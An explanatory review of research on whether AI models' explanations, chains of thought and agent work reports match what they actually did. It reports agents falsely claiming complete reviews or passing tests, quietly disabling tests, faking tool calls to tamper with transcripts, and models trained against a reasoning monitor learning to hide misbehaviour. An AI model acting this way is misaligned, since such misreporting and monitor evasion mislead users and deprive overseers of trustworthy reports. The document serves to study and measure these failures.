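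Suppose a model that hasn't seen the answer assigns equal probability to four possible next words, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If seeing the answer narrows the choice to two equally likely words, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the dependence at that word is 1 bit. A high average means that the answer influences the text throughout, even if the text never states it. A third measure is how much easier the answer is to predict with the reasoning than without it.

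Peng and colleagues tested one remedy, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. This removed some of the telltale words, which made the rationalisation harder to see, but it also made the choice of each token depend more on the answer. The researchers compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking for it, though something similar may not happen inside a model.

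A better method was to have the model first outline the abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then write the full reasoning from that outline. This lowered all three measures. Students trained on a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning from a model that was told to hide the answer.

### When a task needs the reasoning

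In most of these experiments, the model could have answered without writing out any reasoning. It can simply use a hint that gives the answer away, and even small models judge the plausibility of a sentence about football fairly well without reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happens when the model needs the reasoning to answer. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

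METR first dealt with a flaw in the multiple-choice version of the hint test, where a model can change its answer by chance. Without any hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 hard science questions wrong on a first attempt, then got 16 of those right on a second. If there had been a hint, researchers might have counted such changes as hidden uses of the hint. METR therefore switched to difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are almost impossible to guess, and kept only problems that the model had failed ten times in a row.

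METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work it out without writing anything down. Among the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for that, METR found only three in which the model might have neither shown the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been mislabelled.

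This standard is looser than Anthropic's. In METR's example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model might write that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7 to get 23. METR's standard accepts this reasoning because it shows all of the arithmetic, but Anthropic's would count it as unfaithful because it gives a false account of where the sum came from. When METR applied the stricter standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

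METR also tested whether a reader could detect that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. It did nearly as well when the clue was easy and the reasoning often didn't mention it, probably because the model being tested couldn't solve these problems, so its reasoning contained no real solution.

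The set-up was unnatural in ways that may have made the models look better than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR gave the models a prompt that pressed them to use clues, which may also have made them mention clues more. METR does not claim that all important behaviour would show up in the written reasoning. For instance, a model could let an applicant's race affect its view of a CV without needing to reason about it.

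The set of tasks that need written reasoning isn't fixed either. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is an explanation only if somebody has checked it. They say a faithful explanation must include every critical cause of the answer, and its steps must affect the answer, but it needn't describe every internal computation.

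They doubt that current models can reliably meet even this standard, because a model computes many things in parallel but writes only one sequence of text. Given 24 ÷ 3, it may at the same time recall the answer as a fact, recognise the 8 times table and carry out the division, while its text describes long division. If one of these routes fails, another may supply the same answer, so a written step can be correct without affecting the answer.

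They also surveyed 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, using GPT-4o to classify them. About 22% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep reading chains of thought to monitor models. METR warns against taking chains of thought at face value, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of them are faithful.

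Researchers disagree about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava attribute it to the loss of detail when a complicated process is compressed into a few sentences. Barez and colleagues argue that any notable rate of unfaithfulness is dangerous. For someone who wants to know why a model gave its answer, Barez and colleagues have the better case, because a hint that changed the answer is a critical cause, and an explanation that omits it misses the main point. But the omission alone doesn't show that the remaining reasons are false or had no effect.

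Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning improves an answer because of what the words say. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. His group found that a model trained on irrelevant reasoning did no worse on a formal task. Other researchers got models to solve problems with strings of dots in place of reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with Kambhampati. He says that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some of the best-known critical results came from models that are now obsolete.

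nostalgebraist's answer to the experiments with dots is that they work only after special training and give a model less than words do. Dots let it do more computation side by side, but they can't carry the result of one step forward to the next. For a long calculation, the model has to write its intermediate results down in some form. In principle that form could be a code that no human can read. METR's runs are evidence that, in those three models, it was usually plain language.

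Whether written reasoning is good enough depends largely on what people want to use it for. Someone watching for planned sabotage needs only enough of the plan to appear in the reasoning, and a complicated plan probably requires some writing. A doctor who asks why a model flagged a scan needs the actual cause, which may be a simple association that the model never had to write out. METR's results support using the reasoning to detect sabotage, but they give the doctor little reason to trust it as an explanation.

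Training could also weaken the first use. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if this had happened to a commercial model.

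## Asking a language model why it did something

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model writes an explanation by continuing the text, as it writes everything else. It can draw on the conversation so far, including its earlier reply, and on general knowledge of why people give such replies, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on common sense about stockings. It may also use the activations that produced its earlier reply. In most current models, the computation of each new token can use activations from earlier positions, so some trace of how the model reached its answer may survive.

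In an example from Anthropic, a model's explanation came mostly from general knowledge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

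The model's explanation matches how schools teach addition, and it is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the calculation the researchers traced involved no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't show how common such mismatches are.

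### The secret number

Suppose a user tells a model to secretly pick a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". A few questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that the model may not have chosen a number earlier, even though its answer looks like a report of that choice.

A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so the text so far determines its internal state. All games that reach "DONE" through the same words are therefore in the same state. If the model later answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, after identical questions, the difference must come from the random draw of the final answer, not from a hidden 7 that only the first game contained. Even if the randomness is removed and the model answers 7 every time, this doesn't show that 7 was chosen earlier. The question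 adds text and so changes the state, which may be what leads the model to produce 7.

Shkolnikov tested this by giving Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread across all ten. In a control, the prompt also stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the number listed at option 8 instead of its position, they were right in all 160 cases. In another control, the model named an option at random and its choice stayed in the conversation. Its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

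The model's explanations followed the same pattern. Once an option had appeared in the conversation as the model's choice, the model gave reasons for that option. When the prompt also gave a reason for the choice (that the option was even-numbered), the model repeated that reason.

These controls stored the choice in the text, so they show that a model can read a choice there, but not that it could retrieve one held only in its activations. The argument rules out only a choice that differs between identical games. The shared state could still favour one number in every game, as a person might always lean towards 7. A model that writes private reasoning before "DONE" could record a number there and report it later if the reasoning stayed in the conversation.

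Other researchers had asked models to reveal their secret choice at several points in a guessing game and treated changes in the answers as changes in an internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice had been stored, but almost none when one had been.

### Telling people and models that they chose the other answer

In the Lund card trick, people defended a photograph they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to preference labelling, in which people compare chatbot replies so that developers can train models on their preferences. Fifty participants recruited online each picked the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

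Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had preferred a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's justification pointed it out. Nine people who had never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Other justifications matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that these participants partly remembered their choice. Many preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

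Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. After each model picked a reply and explained why, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had preferred it.

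The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test, leaving only the letter of the chosen reply. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. The letter alone was enough to show that the claim was false, but the model often failed to use it.

Wu concludes that models detect swaps by shallow text matching. That fits DeepSeek-R1 and three other models whose acceptance rose significantly, but six models stayed nearly perfect when they had only the letter. Matching text is also a good way for a model to check which reply it chose, though it provides no evidence about why the model chose it.

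Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3 12B was also more likely to keep its first answer when it could see it. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, often with advice attributed to another model. It switched 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

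Wu's models gave way far more often to open pressure than to false claims. In the open-pressure test, Wu correctly told them which reply they had picked, but said the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. This failure differs from choice blindness because a model can change its verdict without misreporting its earlier choice.

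Wu also examined how mistaken preferences would affect reward models, which developers train on preference data to score replies. Wu trained two reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of its labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The average gap between its scores for better and worse replies halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for the larger model. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring reply was no better than choosing at random.

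In the experiment with people, Wu made the swaps after participants had chosen. The result suggests that they would seldom catch a wrongly recorded preference, but it doesn't show that real datasets contain errors on this scale.

### What would count as introspection

A model that rereads its earlier choice is consulting the conversation, as any other reader could. To test whether it can report on its own activations, researchers need to know what those activations contain. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for such a report to count as introspective:

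- Accuracy: the description has to be true. The account of carrying the 1 fails here.
- Grounding: the internal state has to cause the description, so that a different state would have produced a different one. A model that calls itself a language model because its developers trained it to is accurate, but it hasn't inspected anything.
- Internality: the influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it keeps writing about the sea, and infers that it is preoccupied with the sea, has only read its own text.
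- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The push may have simply chosen the word.

Grounding distinguishes a self-report from a lucky guess. Lindsey tested for it by inserting known concepts into the activations of several Claude models. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. The resulting list of numbers can be added to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a thought this way, asked whether it noticed one, and added the numbers while it answered.

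A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it noticed something before naming the concept, and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective insertion strength and layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation). In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice one. Inserting the same concepts didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result.

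Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", and the model said it had detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong insertions made the model write nonsense. Even in the successful trials, the experiment could confirm only part of what the model said. When the model described an inserted concept as "overly intense", Lindsey could check the concept but not the intensity, and warns that such details may be confabulated. The evidence for the fourth condition is indirect. Saying "yes, I notice something" seems to require a step beyond simply naming the concept, but Lindsey did not identify that step inside the model.

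### Answers written on the model's behalf

Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user asking about an earlier answer. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but then filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation but inserted the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the answer. The model called the word an accident less often. Sometimes it accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Inserting an unrelated concept had less effect, and inserting bread only after the answer didn't produce a similar change.

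The visible text was the same in every version, so the model must have used information from its earlier activations. This undermines Sarkar's assumption that a later explanation cannot draw on the earlier computation, at least for this model. But the model's account of its past was also wrong, because it had not written the word.

It is less clear that the model's answer drew on a record of its intentions. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the insertion had not replaced the text it read. But the insertion may have made "bread" seem like a fitting response to the sentence without making it seem like a word the model had planned.

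### How an inserted concept becomes a report

Critics have suggested that models in these experiments notice only that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a stricter task where the text never changed. They inserted a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

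| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing was inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers had selected concepts that each model located well, so these scores are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general. Neither placing the concept's name in the text without an insertion nor inserting random numbers of the same overall size produced accurate answers.

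Zou and colleagues then looked for the components that produced the reports, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, a group of "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an insertion, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information.

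This is good evidence of grounding, because changing the components changes the report, but what the models report is very simple. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe trained on its activations.

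Early in training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. After pretraining, but before any training as a chatbot, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even in an untrained model with random parameters, the probe reached 37%, compared with about 11% by chance. The alteration thus leaves a conspicuous trace, which a model could learn to detect without gaining any broader view of its own computation. Rubin and colleagues note that they haven't shown the model uses the same trace as the probe. The model's score also depended heavily on the method, and fell to 37.7% when they made the alteration at a later layer.

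### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Researchers have also applied Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an informed outsider to models, using states that nobody inserted.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict it, which the researchers took as a sign of privileged access.

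Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence of introspection. A model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure its knowledge of language without asking it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked models for judgments such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lindsey adds that Song and colleagues attribute apparent self-knowledge to similarity, because models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones and a model is most similar to itself.

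Song's negative result is compatible with Lindsey's successes, because an inserted concept is a strong, artificial signal and a judgment about grammar involves no such signal. Asking a model why it preferred one word to another is more like Song's experiment than Lindsey's, so Lindsey's successes give little reason to trust the answer.

### Training models to describe themselves

Training can make self-reports more accurate, at least on narrow tasks. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, so the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense. According to Lindsey, the models could then report the weights without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

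In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can give accurate reports without being trained to. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines that differed in attributes like noise and price. The training data included the option each character should pick, but not the weights behind the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with weights estimated from its choices.

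| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reported weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These figures are correlations. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well but never became good at describing how they chose, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what their choices showed.

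Atkinson and colleagues think the model has to store preferences in early enough layers for the machinery that produces descriptions to use them. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave much better reports when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

They also tried to measure grounding without relying on what a model said. They scored how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to making choices and to reporting weights, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. One would expect this difference if accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, they had built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect training length.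 The task also concerns general preferences, whereas a user usually wants to know what produced one particular answer.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a trained report is grounded. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can make a model better at detecting inserted concepts, but that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the relevant one. Rubin and colleagues cite an experiment that reduced this problem by directly altering the signals during training, which helps a model learn which one matters.

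A model may also need training to report a state that ordinary questions don't bring out. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) inserted a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still read when the model answered. Under ordinary questioning, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. With training, the model could name the state without error.

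## AI agents' reports compared with their logs

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files and running programs. The software around the model records each tool call and its result in a transcript, and the model writes a report for the user when it finishes. By comparing the two, researchers can check an agent's account of what it did much more directly than a model's account of why it did something, since the causes lie in the model's activations and are hard to examine.

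An agent's transcript lists every tool call, while the server engineer's log might have left out a repair. If an agent says it read a file but received no text from it, the transcript contradicts the claim. The agent also had this evidence when it wrote the report, because its tool calls were part of the text it was continuing, unlike a model that invents a birthday and has no such record to check.

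Transcripts are better evidence about actions than about results. A transcript shows whether an agent ran a test, but it may not show whether the software will work for the user.

### Claiming to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Three involve code: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task has 100 to 519 files to review. The researchers asked agents to report how they had scoped their review and gave them no reason to hide anything.

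Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file, so one such line in a search result was enough, even for a long file. Even by this measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of unopened files. It labelled an incomplete review an overclaim if the report falsely claimed full coverage, an omission if the report didn't mention the gap, and an admission if it did. The table gives the results for all twelve models together and for four of them.

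| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because of overclaims or omissions. Grok-4.6 overclaimed least often of the twelve models, but it misled users more often than Claude Opus 5 did. It usually didn't mention the files it had skipped, even though the instructions asked about scope.

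The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Most of this difference probably comes from the unread files rather than the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8%), but their readers knew that some files still needed checking.

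In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they saw fewer than half of the lines. Agents could also misdescribe what they had seen. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, some of its reports restated the flawed step in its correct form and approved it. The reports also said that every step was justified, although the flawed step was the only one with no justification. This error resembles that of the man who remembers a cake at a birthday dinner because birthdays usually have one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page, but they haven't established this.

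These rates don't apply to all agent work. The researchers made the tasks large and tedious partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared 435 reports with the records of the preceding work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Fifty-seven reports had three or more. Their definition of "unfaithful" covers unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones.

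*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe misrepresentations of success and found a much lower rate, around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In some of these, the agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from separate cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims fell into more than one of these four categories. The percentages describe errors that users noticed, and a user is probably more likely to notice a fix that doesn't work than a wrong file count.

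In one case, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code was discarding every batch of database commands because each batch began with a comment.

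The transcript supported the claim that the agent had added code, but not the claim that the tables now existed. The routine as written could not have created them. The server engineer's claim about a memory leak similarly went beyond her log.

Many of the false reports came after real work and successful checks. One agent said that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version that was still running. Another passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A user who confirmed that these checks had passed would still have been misled.

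Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction would have been about the software still being broken rather than about the false report.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their categories of error to check a report against the earlier transcript. They compared it with the same model when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The last column of the table, macro-F1, combines the rates of missed errors and false alarms, and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally.

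| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Some of the detector's errors were arguable. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent never checked that the file was there. The researchers accepted the claim because that kind of installation normally creates the file. They wrote both the detector's categories and the labels used to score it, so its score partly reflects how closely it matches their standards.

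### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions. They used the same SWE-chat collection as Yang, so the two sets of results aren't independent. Across the sessions they could score, out of 5,851, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This figure mostly measures how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims could cover at most four of 59 actions, or about 7%. A claim to have updated a dozen files would count as mentioning only one action.

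In one of the more worrying examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, when it had only inspected existing work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of what happened. They represented the plan, the log and the report as sequences of broad action types, such as reading and writing. They scored each report by how much of it matched the plan, in order, minus how much matched the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (correlation 0.55).

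Some of this correlation, which looks like post-hoc rationalisation, comes from how the score is defined. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a drift towards the plan than it seems.

The researchers also wanted to measure false claims, so they had a language model judge whether the logs supported each claim. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts because it agreed with a human on only 56% of 99 claims, and most of its errors favoured the agent. Automated checks like this need testing before anyone relies on them.

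### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

AI agents' reports of failure may deserve more trust than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the files, the coding agents' actions and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of completion, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

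If the nine contradictions had been spread at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the completion claims would have been about 1.6%. But the same few models wrote many of the reports, so this calculation overstates the evidence. An admission of failure may also be easier to get right, because the model is claiming less.

The contradicted reports were wrong about things the agents could have checked. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run that version. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all the agent's citations worked, but in the previous round's feedback, both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100 with no matching citations.

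In another part of the study, the coding agents added features to existing agents and delivered a result in 33 runs. In 13 of these, the modified agent overclaimed, reporting an outcome that its own records contradicted. One said that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

### Why agents overclaim

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and every set of files in OverclaimBench fitted within every tested model's window. The largest set took up 76% of the smallest window, and each of the others took up 27% or less, so lack of room doesn't explain why agents left files unopened. Agents might have lost track of a few files during a long job, but that can't be the whole explanation for their claims of full coverage, because those that had read less than a tenth of the material made such claims about as often as those that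 had read nearly all of it.

Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and may repeat the subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 further runs. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
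| Overclaims, as a share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents often misled users even without subagents, so claims relayed from subagents can't be the main cause. Using subagents reduced the share of all reviews that were misleading from about 46% to about 30%, because many more reviews were complete. The misleading share rose among incomplete reviews, but the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been those where agents were already most likely to overclaim, so the rise doesn't show that delegation made agents less honest.

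Another explanation is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, often with one score for a whole job. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, a false claim can score as well as finished work, and admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower. This resembles the argument that models learn to guess when tests give no credit for "I don't know".

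Agents might also learn to overclaim even if the grader never makes a mistake. If every training task is easy enough to finish, agents always do the work they report, so they never learn what to report when they haven't finished. They might then keep reporting success when they stop early on a harder task.

Some evidence directly supports the idea that rewards can produce false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions and learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study, found that models' disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning.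 But OverclaimBench can't show what caused the overclaims it recorded, because the researchers didn't train matching agents with different graders.

Some agents may know that their reports are false, which would make the reports lies rather than confabulations. The transcript shows what information an agent had, but not whether it used that information when it wrote the report. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent.

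*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides indirect evidence of concealment. Across 44 model versions, agents faced tests that conflicted with their instructions. About 83% of the agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict in their reports, compared with about 51% of those that cheated. This gap is consistent with some agents hiding their cheating, but an agent might also satisfy the faulty test without noticing the conflict, and so not mention it.

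The evidence is stronger when an agent's own reasoning shows what it knew. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, so a transcript is reliable evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

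An agent's later admission is weak evidence of what it knew when it wrote the report. It may have discovered the error only when the user complained, as the agent in the database case seems to have done. Models also sometimes confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four behaviours that nobody had trained them to show, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

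### Rewarding honest reports

OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped on other tasks, but it evidently didn't solve the problem in these reviews.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method in which a system message prompts the model to write a "confession" after it answers. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can report it without losing that reward.

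In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11, and labelled the other sentences in the same way. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those (4.4 / 20).

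Models might learn to fool the confession grader just as they fool the grader of their answers. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to grade both. The trained model's word-count answers increasingly fooled the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly all its failures.

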